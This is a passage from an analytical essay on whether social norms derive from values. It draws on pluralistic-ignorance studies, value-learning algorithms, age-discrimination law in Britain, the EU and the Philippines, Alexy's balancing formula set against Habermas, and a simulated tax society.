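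A random half of the men saw the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Of the men who had seen the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who had not. The rise came from men who had not overestimated their neighbours' support, whose sign-up rate rose from 21 to 34 per cent. Men who had overestimated it signed up slightly less often after the correction, though that drop could easily be due to chance.

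Three to five months later, interviewers reached most of the men by phone. The 381 whose answers the researchers could use reported the following.

| Husband's report | Not shown the true figure | Shown the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had been to an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife had a job outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
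| He would sign her up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Average guess at neighbours' support for women working outside the home | 43.9% | 56.6% |

The difference in actual employment is small enough to be chance. The others probably aren't, although they rest on what husbands told an interviewer.

To check whether the men had given the answer they thought a university wanted, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 married men across the country and gave half of them a "list experiment". Some men saw three statements about the labour market, and others saw the same three plus the one about women. Each man reported only how many he agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. Averages of 2.0 and 2.8, for example, would mean that about 80 per cent agreed with the extra statement. The actual estimate was also about 80 per cent, close to the 82 per cent who agreed when asked directly.

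They also tested the correction on women. A survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Of the women told nothing about men's opinions, 18 per cent chose the malls. The share was 15 percentage points higher among those told that 82 per cent of young married men supported women working outside the home.

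A norm against women working outside the home held back families in which the husband did not endorse it. But the men's guesses do not neatly fit Bursztyn and colleagues' definition of pluralistic ignorance, in which most people wrongly believe that *most* others disagree with them. The median guess in the hotel was 67 per cent, so the typical man thought that most of his neighbours agreed with him. (The uncorrected men's later guess of 44 per cent about their neighbourhood fits the definition better, but nobody paid them to be accurate.) Bicchieri's account can accommodate the 67 per cent guess, since a man may consider disapproval from a third of his neighbours enough reason to follow the norm.

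Saying that something "should be allowed" is also a weak endorsement. A man can think the law should let women work in offices and still prefer his own wife to stay at home. Even after the correction, about two-thirds of the men took the $5 or failed to give their wife's details. Some of their wives may not have wanted a job. Others may already have had one, since 65 per cent of the men said their wives were employed. Most of these women worked from home, often answering customers' calls.

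The correction might have changed some men's own opinions as well as their beliefs about others, but the researchers did not ask for those opinions again. Among the 65 men who opposed women working outside the home, the correction raised sign-ups by about 11 percentage points, an estimate too imprecise to rely on. If the increase is real, either these men changed their minds or they went along with a majority they disagreed with. In the second case, they would have conformed against their own values, as their neighbours had, but in favour of women working rather than against it.

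### Other countries and other questions

Surveys elsewhere have found the same kind of error. *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023, revised January 2026) draws on interviews with 66,214 people in 60 countries. In every country, most men and most people overall thought women should have the freedom to work outside the home, but people underestimated that support. They underestimated men's support more than women's.

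This makes the Saudi finding more credible but also harder to interpret. Support in Norway is close to unanimous, and Norwegians underestimate it too, yet no norm keeps Norwegian women at home. Underestimating support for women's work is therefore not enough to sustain a norm against it. Part of the error seems to come from a general tendency to overestimate how common minority views are. If 95 per cent of people hold an opinion, a guess can be at most five points too high but up to 95 points too low. The error probably matters only where people think opponents are numerous or powerful enough to make trouble for them.

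People can also overestimate how much others support a norm. Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues asked people about giving women priority when hiring leaders. In the more gender-equal countries, people thought this was more popular than it was, mainly because they overestimated women's support. An observer there could wrongly conclude that most women want this priority.

*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh. Students of both sexes largely repeated the underestimate when they answered the original questions about women's work, but the pattern was markedly different for questions about how that work affects the family. A community may support women's right to work and still worry about what happens at home when they do, so there may be no single answer to whether its members endorse the norm.

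*The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how such misperceptions form and fade in "tight" cultures, which have strict norms, and "loose" ones, whose norms are more flexible. It recommends sharing accurate information in loose cultures. Saudi Arabia is not usually considered loose, so the results from Riyadh suggest that information can sometimes work in other cultures too.

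### Students and drinking

The best-known earlier case is a 1993 study at Princeton University, in which the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that students rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than their friends or the average student. This can't be true of students in general, because they can't on average be less comfortable than the average student. In a 1986 survey, Perkins and Berkowitz had found something similar. Almost two-thirds of students chose a moderate statement as their own view, that getting drunk occasionally was fine if it didn't interfere with grades or responsibilities, and under 20 per cent chose a more permissive one. But over 60 per cent thought a more permissive statement described the general attitude on campus.

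*Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) tested whether telling students about this misperception would change how much they drank. During their first week of classes, 452 new students watched a short video and then had a 20-minute discussion. Some groups discussed the misperception and how it might have arisen, while the others discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, 143 of the students answered a questionnaire. Those who had discussed the misperception reported an average of 3.1 drinks a week, compared with 5.1 for the others.

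The difference was barely statistically significant. The study also had no group without a discussion, because the university thought it wrong to leave some students out, so the discussion about responsible decisions could in principle have increased drinking. More puzzlingly, the students' estimates of how comfortable others were improved by about the same amount in both kinds of group. Schroeder and Prentice suggest that learning about the misperception made the drinking norm less binding, without changing how much drinking students thought it called for.

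Most of these students were probably fairly relaxed about campus drinking. On a scale from 1 to 11, with a midpoint of 6, new students rated their own comfort with it at 7.0 on average and other students' comfort at 7.8. They endorsed the norm less than they thought others did, whereas most of the Saudi men rejected the view that kept women at home.

### When a norm changes people's values

People may come to endorse a norm that few of them endorsed at first. Prentice and Miller found that male students' own attitudes to drinking moved over time towards those they wrongly attributed to the average student. If this shift had gone far enough, an observer who inferred from the parties that these men valued heavy drinking would have become right. Women's attitudes didn't shift in this way, but students of both sexes who thought they disagreed with the average student showed signs of alienation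 from the university.

The economist Timur Kuran describes a similar process in politics. In his model, which Ross and Wang (2025) discuss in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, people decide whether to voice their opinions by weighing the satisfaction of sincerity against the damage to their reputation. Someone who values speaking honestly at 3 and expects damage of 5 keeps quiet. Once enough others have spoken up, the expected damage may fall to 2, and she speaks too. A norm can therefore collapse very quickly, as support for the communist governments of Eastern Europe did in 1989. Kuran thinks a norm sometimes survives because people have come to believe what they had been pretending to believe.

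Laws can have this effect too. In a 2019 paper, Eugene Ofosu and three colleagues studied how attitudes to gay people changed as American states legalised same-sex marriage. They used about a million responses, collected over 12 years, from people who had volunteered for online tests of bias. Bias was already falling before legalisation, and it fell faster afterwards in states that legalised same-sex marriage themselves. But bias increased in states that accepted it only when the Supreme Court required them to in 2015. One explanation is that people took a law passed in their own state as a sign of what their neighbours thought, and saw the ruling as forced on them by outsiders.

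Neither the volunteers nor the states that legalised same-sex marriage were a random sample. Falling bias probably helped to bring the laws about, and the laws may then have reduced it further. If so, someone who surveyed one of these states years later would find that the law agreed with most people's values, but could not tell how much each had contributed to the other. This influence would still not amount to deriving a value from a norm, because legalising same-sex marriage went with opposite changes in attitude depending on who had made the decision.

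### Belonging and shame as values

Someone who thinks that norms come from values can reply that people who conform to a norm without endorsing it still act on a value. The husband who keeps his wife at home may care about his neighbours' good opinion, and the student who accepts another drink may want to belong. Riad and colleagues count even a group's wish for more wealth as a value, so it would be hard for them to exclude these motives.

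The experiments give this reply some support. News about their neighbours made a difference to the Saudi men's decisions, as it should have if they wanted to avoid shame. If they had decided purely by whether they approved of women working, the news should have had no effect unless it changed their minds. The follow-up survey also fits this reply, since 61 per cent of the husbands said that their wives had been working at the time of the experiment, but only 8 per cent said that their wives had been working outside the home, where neighbours would notice. Outside jobs also raise problems with transport and childcare, though, so shame needn't be the whole explanation.

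Bicchieri would accept part of the reply. She gives three reasons for conforming: fear of punishment, a wish to please and the belief that other people's expectations are reasonable. The first two can make people follow a norm they dislike, but mostly when somebody is watching. People also care less about pleasing strangers than friends and family. For a norm to survive among strangers who can't check on one another, she argues, enough people must find its demands reasonable. This is a limited form of endorsement, since someone can think it reasonable for others to expect him to follow a rule he would not have chosen.

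A man who wants to belong and believes his neighbours expect him to follow a norm has a reason to follow it. This is one kind of derivation, and it preserves the general idea that people follow norms because of something they care about. But it assumes that other people already support the norm, or seem to. It can explain why each person joins in and why the norm persists, but not why the community has this norm instead of the opposite one. Each of the ten colleagues, wanting to belong, would stay in the office until seven or go home at five depending on what the others did.

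It also gives up the inference from norms to values. People almost everywhere want to belong, so an observer can't tell from that wish whether they think women should work. Belonging doesn't justify the norm's content either. A man who keeps his wife at home to avoid gossip may think the rule unjust and be delighted if it disappeared. The independence claim is therefore right about this norm and most of the men's views on women's work. It is less convincing about all their values, because the wish to avoid shame seems to have helped keep the norm in place. A model of this community would have to represent people's beliefs about one another's opinions as well as the community's norms and values.

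### Learning a society's values from choices

Computer scientists have recently tried to infer values from choices automatically. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) start with a list of values and a simulated world in which agents can follow different courses of action. Each agent compares pairs of these courses, stating which does better on each value and which it prefers overall. The program uses the comparisons on each value to learn a scoring rule for that value, and the whole society shares these rules. It uses the overall preferences to sort the agents into groups and estimate how much weight each group gives to each value. It also learns how to act on each group's behalf.

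In their model, an agent's overall score for a course of action is the weighted sum

w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₘAₘ,

where A₁ to Aₘ are the scores on the m values and the weights w₁ to wₘ add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two values are equality and time with family. A wife's job in a mall scores 0.8 on equality and 0.2 on family time, while the same job done from home scores 0.3 and 0.9. A husband who gives equality a weight of 0.7 scores the mall job at 0.62 and the home job at 0.48, so he prefers the mall. Anyone who prefers it must give equality a weight above about 0.58.

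Now suppose he expects gossip if she works in the mall, which lowers the mall job's score by 0.3, to 0.32. He then chooses the home job. The program has no data on the gossip, so it would estimate his weight on equality at below 0.58. If he then learned that few of his neighbours disapproved, and the reduction shrank to 0.1, the mall job would score 0.52 and he would switch to it. The program's estimate of his weight on equality would rise, although only his beliefs about the neighbours had changed.

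The program's usual checks might not reveal the mistake. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues judge a solution partly by how accurately it recovers each agent's stated preferences. If everyone fears the same gossip, the program could recover those preferences perfectly and still be wrong about everyone's weights. Reading the weights as people's values requires either assuming that the stated preferences come from those values alone, or knowing how much social pressure there was and correcting for it.

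Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) state a similar assumption in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*. Their method applies to agents "whose behaviour is primarily guided by values". They also acknowledge that, even without social pressure, many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour. Both methods have so far learned from simulated agents, whose designers can make the assumption true.

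The method for societies also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much weight they give it. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues cite medicine as a field with such agreement. Equality would be a harder case, because people who take it to mean equal treatment and people who take it to mean equal outcomes would often disagree about which of two tax rules was more equal.

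A designer could add social approval to the list of values. Approval would need a different kind of score, however, because it depends on what other people think, which can change while the action stays the same. The program would need data on what each person believes about the others, like the guesses the men in Riyadh made. Asking for overall preferences in private would also help, but the most protective method, the list experiment, would not work here. It hides each person's answer and gives only the share of the whole group that agrees, whereas the program needs each person's preferences to sort people into groups.

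## Age exceptions in equality law and the dispute over rights as values

We can find out whether a country values equality by reading its statutes instead of guessing from what people do. Many countries ban age discrimination but let shops, employers and governments favour older people. Legislators often put the ban and the exceptions in the same statute, so they can't have overlooked the tension between them. Judges have had to explain why a benefit for older people is lawful when age discrimination is not.

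### Discounts in British equality law

The Equality Act 2010 bans British businesses and public bodies from discriminating by age when they provide services. The ban took effect in October 2012, with exceptions listed in *The Equality Act 2010 (Age Exceptions) Order 2012* (2012). Under one exception, now in the Act's schedule *Services and Public Functions*, someone who gives a concession to people of a particular age group "does not contravene section 29, so far as relating to age discrimination". A concession is any benefit, right or privilege that makes the terms of a service better than those the public usually gets. Age UK (2012), a charity for older people, gives the examples of a hairdresser's 10 per cent discount for customers over 65 and cheaper museum and theatre tickets.

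The hairdresser doesn't have to show that older customers are poorer than younger ones. She may offer the discount just to fill empty chairs on a Tuesday morning. The official explanation, quoted in Medway Council's *Age factsheet*, is that the listed practices are "justifiable, beneficial or needed for good public policy reason", and a discount is at least beneficial to the people who get it. The exception doesn't cover surcharges. A hairdresser might present a surcharge on older customers as a discount for everyone under 65, but if most customers paid the lower price, she would struggle to show that the higher price was the usual one.

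The Open University explains that free bus passes for older people are lawful because they come from a separate statute, the Transport Act 2000, and the Equality Act allows other laws to treat people differently by age. State pensions and the age limits on jury service are lawful for the same reason.

Outside these exceptions, anyone who treats people differently by age has to justify it, and some justifications would probably fail. The University of Cambridge advises that it is likely to be unacceptable to refuse applicants over 40 a place on a medical degree because they may be too old to practise.

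### Justified differences at work in the EU

European Union employment law has no blanket exception for benefits to older people. *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) defines equal treatment as "no direct or indirect discrimination whatsoever" on grounds of religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation. But Article 6 lets member states provide that differences of treatment by age "shall not constitute discrimination" if they are "objectively and reasonably justified by a legitimate aim" and the means are "appropriate and necessary". Its examples include special terms of pay or dismissal that protect older workers, and a minimum length of service for certain benefits.

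A company that gives employees over 60 an extra week's holiday would have to name an aim, such as protecting their health, and show that the extra week helps and that a less unequal arrangement would not work as well. A wish to please its older staff would probably not be enough. The company would find it much harder to defend an extra week for members of one religion, because the directive has no comparable article for direct differences of treatment by religion. The Council's stated reason for making age an exception is that differences of treatment by age can serve employment policy, the labour market and training.

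### The Philippine senior discount

In the Philippines, judges have had to decide whether a benefit for all older people violates a constitutional guarantee of equality. A 1992 law gave people aged 60 or over a 20 per cent discount on medicines, transport, hotels and restaurants if they earned no more than 60,000 pesos a year. In 2004 Congress removed the income limit. Businesses had been able to subtract the whole discount from their tax bill, but the new law let them subtract it only from their taxable income, which saves them much less.

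A chain of drugstores sued. It argued, among other things, that the law denied equal protection because it no longer distinguished older people who could afford their medicine from those who couldn't. The Supreme Court of the Philippines rejected the challenge in *Southern Luzon Drug Corporation v. The Department of Social Welfare and Development* (2017). Under its test, a law may treat a class of people differently if the classification meets four conditions:

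1. It is "based upon substantial distinctions".
2. It is "germane to the purposes of the law".
3. It is not "limited to existing conditions only".
4. It applies "equally to all members of the same class".

The judges found that the discount met all four. People over 60 have fewer chances to work and poorer health, the discount makes medicine more affordable, the problem will continue, and everyone over 60 qualifies. They upheld the law, with Justice Carpio dissenting.

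This test is fairly easy to pass. Almost any rule with a clear age limit meets the last condition. The test also doesn't require judges to consider whether a narrower discount would have worked as well. The judges did ask whether the law was "reasonably necessary" and "not unduly oppressive", but they were considering the burden on drugstores, not on younger customers.

The judges' own arithmetic suggests that younger customers matter. They imagined a shop that buys a drug for 8 pesos and sells it for 10 to a hundred customers, half of whom are entitled to the discount as older or disabled people. Without the discount, the shop makes 200 pesos. If it raises the price to 11.20 after the discount becomes law, it makes 208. The judges took this to show that a sensible business needn't lose money. But the fifty customers who pay full price now spend 60 pesos more in total, while the other fifty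 save only 52, and the shop keeps the remaining 8. Younger customers who aren't disabled therefore help to pay for older customers' discounts, even when the younger customers are sick and the older ones are rich.

Need alone can't easily explain why Congress dropped the income limit in 2004. The judges cited a second purpose for the discount, quoting an earlier ruling that it also honours older people for their working lives and that this practice is part of Filipino culture. Honour fits a discount for everyone over 60 much better than need does. The judges also called it "the height of ingratitude" to treat well-off older people as undeserving, although Congress had excluded them for twelve years. The 1992 law is easier to derive from care for people in need, and the 2004 law from care and honour together.

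The Constitution's wording supports the judges' reading less than they suggested. It gives priority to the "underprivileged sick, elderly, disabled, women, and children", and they concluded that it sets no income condition. But "underprivileged" could apply to the whole list, in which case a rich pensioner would have no claim to priority. In a later case over a golf club, the welfare department made a similar argument about the statute, saying that the discount covered only basic goods for underprivileged older people. *Senior Citizen Discount Does Not Apply to Golf and Country Club Membership* (2023), the Supreme Court of the Philippines' summary of the ruling, reports that the Court rejected that argument too. Older members must pay full membership dues, because membership isn't a sale of goods or services, but they get 20 per cent off their lockers.

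### A free bus pass at 65

Courts in Europe and many other places use a stricter procedure called the proportionality test, which has four steps. A city that gave everyone over 65 a free bus pass might defend the policy as follows.

The city has to name a **legitimate aim**, meaning a purpose that the law accepts. Helping older people reach shops, doctors and friends would surely qualify, but winning their votes would not.

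To be suitable, the pass must contribute something to that aim. This requirement is easy to meet, since free travel is bound to get some older people out of the house. A pass valid only between two and four in the morning would probably fail, because older people would lose hardly anything if the city abolished it.

**Necessity** requires that no equally effective measure would treat younger passengers less unequally. Free travel for everyone would remove the inequality but cost far more. A pass for older people on low incomes would be cheaper, but some who qualified would probably never apply, and younger people on low incomes would still pay.

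**Balance.** Finally, the benefit must be important enough to justify the unequal treatment. Most younger passengers can afford the fare, while an older person without a pass may stay at home.

The pass would probably survive a legal challenge, but much depends on how the city describes its aim. If the aim is to help older people get about, age is part of the aim and the pass looks necessary. If it is to help people who can't afford the fare, age is only a proxy for low income, and a pass for anyone on a low income might serve the aim better. The city's lawyers would prefer the first description, but a court that accepted it without asking why older people in particular need help would let the city assume most of what it has to prove.

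Under the British exception for age-based discounts, a hairdresser who offers one does not have to justify it individually. Parliament in effect weighed the competing considerations once for all such concessions. This is reasonable when the benefits are small and a lawsuit would cost more than a customer could save from a lifetime of discounts.

### The Lüth judgment and Alexy's weight formula

The idea that judges should balance rights against one another owes much to a German dispute over a film boycott, which Alexy (2003) describes in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*. Lüth had called on cinemas and the public to boycott new films by Veit Harlan, who had made the antisemitic propaganda film *Jud Süß* under the Nazis. A Hamburg court ordered Lüth to stop because it considered the boycott contrary to public policy under the Civil Code.

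In 1958 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned that order. It held that constitutional rights also embody "an objective order of values", which applies to all areas of law, including disputes between private citizens. The judges therefore had to weigh free expression against the opposing interests, whereas they could have asked only whether a call for a boycott was free expression and whether the Civil Code validly limited it. They decided for Lüth.

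Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, prefers to speak of principles rather than values. A principle, in his sense, is a norm that requires people to realise something "to the greatest extent possible, given the legal and factual possibilities". Suitability and necessity concern the factual possibilities. A measure is unsuitable if it harms equality without helping anyone, and unnecessary if another would help as much and harm equality less. In either case, the government can better protect equality without sacrificing the competing principle. The legal possibilities depend on competing principles, when a gain for one means a loss for the other.

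A principle of equality is binding, like a norm, but a government can satisfy it to different degrees, as it can a value. This complicates Sileno and Zurek's contrast between norms and values.

Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, expresses balancing as a formula. For two competing principles i and j, the weight of i in a particular case is

Wᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ · Wᵢ · Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ · Wⱼ · Rⱼ).

Iᵢ is how seriously the measure interferes with principle i, and Iⱼ is how seriously principle j would be harmed without the measure. Each is light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the general importance of the two principles, and they cancel out if they are equal. Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side: 1 if certain, ½ if plausible and ¼ if merely not evidently false. If the result is above 1, principle i outweighs principle j and the measure is disproportionate;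 if it is below 1, the measure is proportionate.

Suppose the bus pass interferes lightly with equal treatment, and that without it older people's mobility would suffer moderately. The two principles are equally important in general, and younger passengers certainly pay more. If it is also certain that older people would go out less without the pass, the weight of equal treatment is 1 / (2 × 1) = ½, and the pass stands. If this is only plausible, the weight is 1 / (2 × ½) = 1, a tie. If it is merely not evidently false, the weight is 1 / (2 × ¼) = 2, and the pass fails. So whether the pass is compatible with the right to equality can depend on empirical evidence, such as a survey of bus passengers.

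When the two principles tie, balancing does not settle the matter and legislators may choose. With three grades on each side, ties make up three of the nine possible combinations, so a city could often keep or abolish the pass without violating either principle. As with Hansson's ranking of actions, agreement about values does not fully determine which norms to adopt.

Alexy does not think that judges can measure rights precisely, and he uses the numbers only to illustrate the structure of their reasoning. He also uses the formula to work backwards from a decision. The Constitutional Court upheld a ban on cannabis although it thought the evidence of danger only plausible. Even if the danger to public health counted as serious (4), merely plausible evidence (½) would reduce its weight to 4 × ½ = 2, so the ban could be justified only if it interfered with liberty at most moderately. This is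 a fair way to find out what the judges must have assumed, but it would be circular as a defence of the ban, because it infers the weight of liberty from the decision that the weight is meant to justify.

### Habermas's fire wall

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought it a mistake to treat rights as values. In his view, a norm is either valid or not, and a valid norm binds everyone it addresses. Values are a community's shared preferences, which compete for priority and which another community may reasonably rank differently. Habermas also held that once we know what is morally right, we know there are no good reasons to act otherwise, although we may still be tempted. But someone who knows that a holiday would be pleasant may still have good reasons not to take it.

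If rights are values, enough of another value can outweigh them. A café might turn away customers over 70 because its young regulars enjoy the place more without them. A judge who weighed equality against enjoyment would have to ask how many regulars there were and how much they minded. Habermas would say that their enjoyment is the wrong sort of reason. In a passage that Alexy quotes, he warns that a "fire wall" collapses when any policy goal can compete with a right. He adds that judges have no rational standards for the weighing and do it arbitrarily or by habit. In his view, a judgment reached this way can reflect a community's way of life more or less adequately, but it can't be right or wrong.

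Under his own test, as Rosenfeld explains it in *Law as Discourse*, a norm is legitimate only if everyone it might affect would accept it for good reasons in a discussion where all had an equal chance to speak and each considered the matter from everyone else's position. The bus pass has a decent chance of meeting this test, since a woman of 30 could accept that getting about becomes harder with age and that she will probably be old herself one day. The customers the café turns away could hardly accept its rule.

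But it is hard to see how people could reach such an agreement without any weighing. The woman of 30 has to consider older people's interest in travelling and her own interest in cheaper fares. If she decides theirs matters more in this case, she has made a comparison much like the last step of the proportionality test. Habermas could answer that she is looking for a general rule that everyone can accept, not adding up preferences. This approach would exclude the café's reasons from the start, an advantage over open-ended balancing, but she couldn't use it to decide whether the pass should start at 60 or 70.

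He also doesn't want to keep values out of law entirely. Pelliciari and Leal (2022), in *Legalidade e Valor*, describe a *partial* refusal of values, meant to stop the state from using law to impose one group's idea of a good life. On this view, citizens and their representatives can argue for a senior discount because they wish to honour older people, but a judge should be more careful. When the Philippine judges appealed to a cultural practice of honouring the elderly, they made one tradition part of their reasoning about everyone's rights, including those of citizens who don't share it.

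### Alexy's reply and Putnam's criticism

Alexy answers with a case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court in Düsseldorf awarded him 12,000 marks, and the magazine complained to the Constitutional Court. The judges considered the award a serious interference with free expression, because it might make the magazine more timid. They thought "born murderer" did the officer moderate harm at most, since the magazine had given other people similar joke titles and had called the federal president a "born citizen". Alexy's scale scores a serious interference as 4 and a moderate one as 2, so free expression has a weight of 4/2 = 2 here, and the award was disproportionate. But "cripple" was humiliating and did serious harm, which makes the weight 4/4 = 1, and the judges let the award stand for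 that insult.

Since the judges gave reasons for each grade, Alexy concludes that they weren't weighing arbitrarily and that others can criticise their judgment as mistaken. This is a good answer to the charge that balancing has no rational standards, but it doesn't show that the reasons lead to only one result. Alexy admits that the grade for "born murderer" is highly disputed. If the judges had called that harm serious too, the first part of the case would have ended in a tie as well. But applying a strict rule also takes judgment. In the earlier dispute, the Hamburg court had to decide whether a boycott of Harlan's films was contrary to public policy, and the Constitutional Court rejected its conclusion.

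Another objection is that the things being balanced have no common measure. The American judge Antonin Scalia said that balancing was like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. *On Apples and Oranges* calls this misleading, because competing rights and public goods are more like apples and oranges. Alexy answers that judges compare how much an insult and a sum of money each matter from the point of view of the constitution, rather than comparing the two directly. Similarly, a city must decide what a bus fare and a lonely afternoon both matter for before it can compare them.

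Alexy responds to Habermas's concern about the fire wall by arguing that rights resist more strongly as interference becomes more serious. On a finer scale, with nine grades that double from 1 to 256, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub gives freedom a weight of 256. If the grades ran from 1 to 9 and judges subtracted the lower from the higher, the result would be only 8. Doubling makes grave violations extremely hard to justify, and Alexy thinks that stronger reasons can scarcely ever justify them. But this isn't quite what Habermas wanted, because an equally grave reason on the other side would still offset the interference and bring the weight back down to 1.

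Some critics make the opposite complaint, that balancing gives rights too much force. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* attributes to Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde the worry that balancing deprives the democratic process of its central role. For example, a court that could strike down any bus pass it found slightly disproportionate would soon be making transport policy. Alexy can reply that legislators decide when the competing considerations weigh equally, though judges still determine whether they do.

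The American philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked the sharp division between norms and values on which Habermas's argument rests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Putnam and others, including Seyla Benhabib and Thomas McCarthy, argued that Habermas can't keep the two apart because his notion of value enters into his account of valid norms. In the *Titanic* case, for example, "Nobody may humiliate a disabled person in print" is a norm, but people can't apply it unless they know what is humiliating, and they learn that from what their community admires, despises and finds painful. Similarly, someone with no idea what makes a life go well couldn't tell whether older people need a bus pass.

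Habermas conceded part of this, writing of a "hidden link" between justice and the common good. But he thought the link supported his view of morality, because he believed morality grew out of solidarity between people. The philosopher Matthias Kettner objected that the division was true only by "terminological fiat". Rainer Forst is among the few who defend the division.

Putnam's criticism is convincing about what norms contain, but less so about how they work. The norm against humiliation depends on values for its meaning, but it is still a prohibition. An editor can't make up for one humiliating article by printing ten kind ones, as he could if his only task were to increase the total amount of respect. This partly supports the independence claim. A model could reasonably store the norm and the value separately, but it couldn't define every norm without mentioning values, because some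 norms contain words like "humiliating".

### Conflict, limit or part of equality

Whether a justified exception conflicts with equality doesn't depend on what a statute calls it. If it did, legislators could remove any conflict by redefining a word. Under Article 6 of the EU directive, treating workers differently because of age is not discrimination if it is justified, which seems to make such treatment part of what equality means. But the article opens with "Notwithstanding Article 2(2)", which implies that without Article 6 the same treatment would have counted as discrimination.

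Other parts of the directive are clearer. Member states may exempt their armed forces from the rules on age to keep them fit for combat. This exemption limits equality to serve a different goal. By contrast, Article 7 permits measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to age, "with a view to ensuring full equality in practice". An example would be a training course reserved for workers over 55 whom employers keep rejecting.

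To classify an exception, it helps to ask whether someone who cared only about equality would have a reason to adopt it. She would want the training course, and probably the bus pass if older people find it harder than others to get about. She would have no reason to honour people over 60 with cheaper golf lockers, or to help a hairdresser fill empty chairs. The Philippine discount is mixed, since she might support it for a poor widow's medicine but not for a rich widow's hotel room.

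Even the exceptions she supports limit equal treatment, because they apply different rules to people of different ages. A woman of 64 with arthritis pays her fare while a fit man of 66 travels free with a city pass. On Alexy's account, the city has interfered with the woman's right to equal treatment, perhaps justifiably, and her complaint still counts for something even when other reasons outweigh it. If Habermas is right and the pass is a rule that everyone could accept, it is harder to say what she can still complain about. Alexy's account seems better, because the woman's complaint gives the city a reason to offer the pass to people of any age who have trouble walking.

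## A simulated society that chooses its tax rules by its values

When judges balance rights, they have to estimate how much a bus pass helps older people and how seriously it harms equal treatment. Computer scientists can calculate such effects if the society is simple enough to simulate. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) describes a toy society that collects and redistributes taxes. A program simulates the society under many versions of the tax rules and keeps the version that does best on a chosen value. Riad and colleagues adapted this society for the model they introduced with the example about older people.

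### Two hundred agents and four norms

The society has 200 agents, who start with random amounts of money between 0 and 100. The program ranks them by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. Ten of the agents are evaders, who try to avoid tax in every round, and the other 190 always pay. Four norms govern each round:

1. The collection norm sets a tax rate for each wealth group, as a fraction of its members' wealth.
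2. The redistribution norm sets each group's share of the common fund, after the fund has grown by 5 per cent. Members of a group split its share equally, and evaders get their part too.
3. The detection norm sets the chance of catching an evader, which can't exceed one half.
4. The fines norm sets what a caught evader pays on top of the tax. Nobody can lose more than they own.

Choosing a set of norms means choosing twelve numbers: five tax rates, five shares of the fund, a probability and a fine. Montes and Sierra don't present the result as a realistic tax code.

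The model expresses each value as a formula that scores the society from −1 to 1 after ten rounds. The equality score is 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index. Initial wealth is distributed uniformly between 0 and 100, which gives a Gini index of about a third and an equality score of 0.34.

Fairness here means only that evaders should end up poor. Its score is 2p − 1, where p is the share of evaders in the poorest fifth of the society. The score is 1 if all ten evaders are in that fifth, 0 if five are, and −1 if none are. If evasion doesn't affect wealth, about a fifth of the evaders will be there, and the score will be about −0.6.

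The alignment of a set of norms N with a value v is the expected score of the final state:

alignment(N, v) = E[score on v of the final state under N].

Since luck affects who gets caught, the program runs the society 500 times under each set of norms and averages the results. It looks for good norms with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates breeding. It starts with 100 random sets of norms. To make a new set, it draws two at random and keeps the better one, repeats this to find a partner, and blends the two winners' numbers. After many generations, the scores are much higher. The table shows the norms that Montes and Sierra found for each value and for the best compromise between them, with rates and shares listed from the poorest group to the richest.

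| | No taxes or fines | Best for equality | Best for fairness | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates (%) | 0 for all | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 |
| Shares of the fund (%) | 20 each | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 |
| Chance of catching an evader | 0% | 44% | 45% | 45% |
| Fine | 0% | 61% | 56% | 85% |
| Equality score | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
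| Fairness score | −0.59 | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The equality norms tax all groups at fairly similar rates, so richer agents pay more, and then return a similar amount to most groups. If the five groups start with average wealth of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, then after one round under these norms the averages are about 23, 38, 51, 65 and 76, leaving out evaders. After ten rounds most of the gaps have closed.

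After one round under the fairness norms, the same groups are at about 13, 54, 92, 54 and 44. These norms take most from the two richest groups, where undetected evaders tend to gather, and give most to the middle group, whose members mostly pay their taxes. The poorest group pays almost nothing and gets almost nothing back, so an evader who falls into it has little chance of moving up.

Honest agents are also stuck in that group. It has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 members have paid their taxes in every round. The fairness formula doesn't count them, and nothing else in the search protects them. Few people would call this society fair in the ordinary sense.

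### A lopsided conflict

In an earlier paper on the same model, *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (2021), Montes and Sierra conclude that pursuing equality is bad for fairness, while pursuing fairness is reasonably good for equality.

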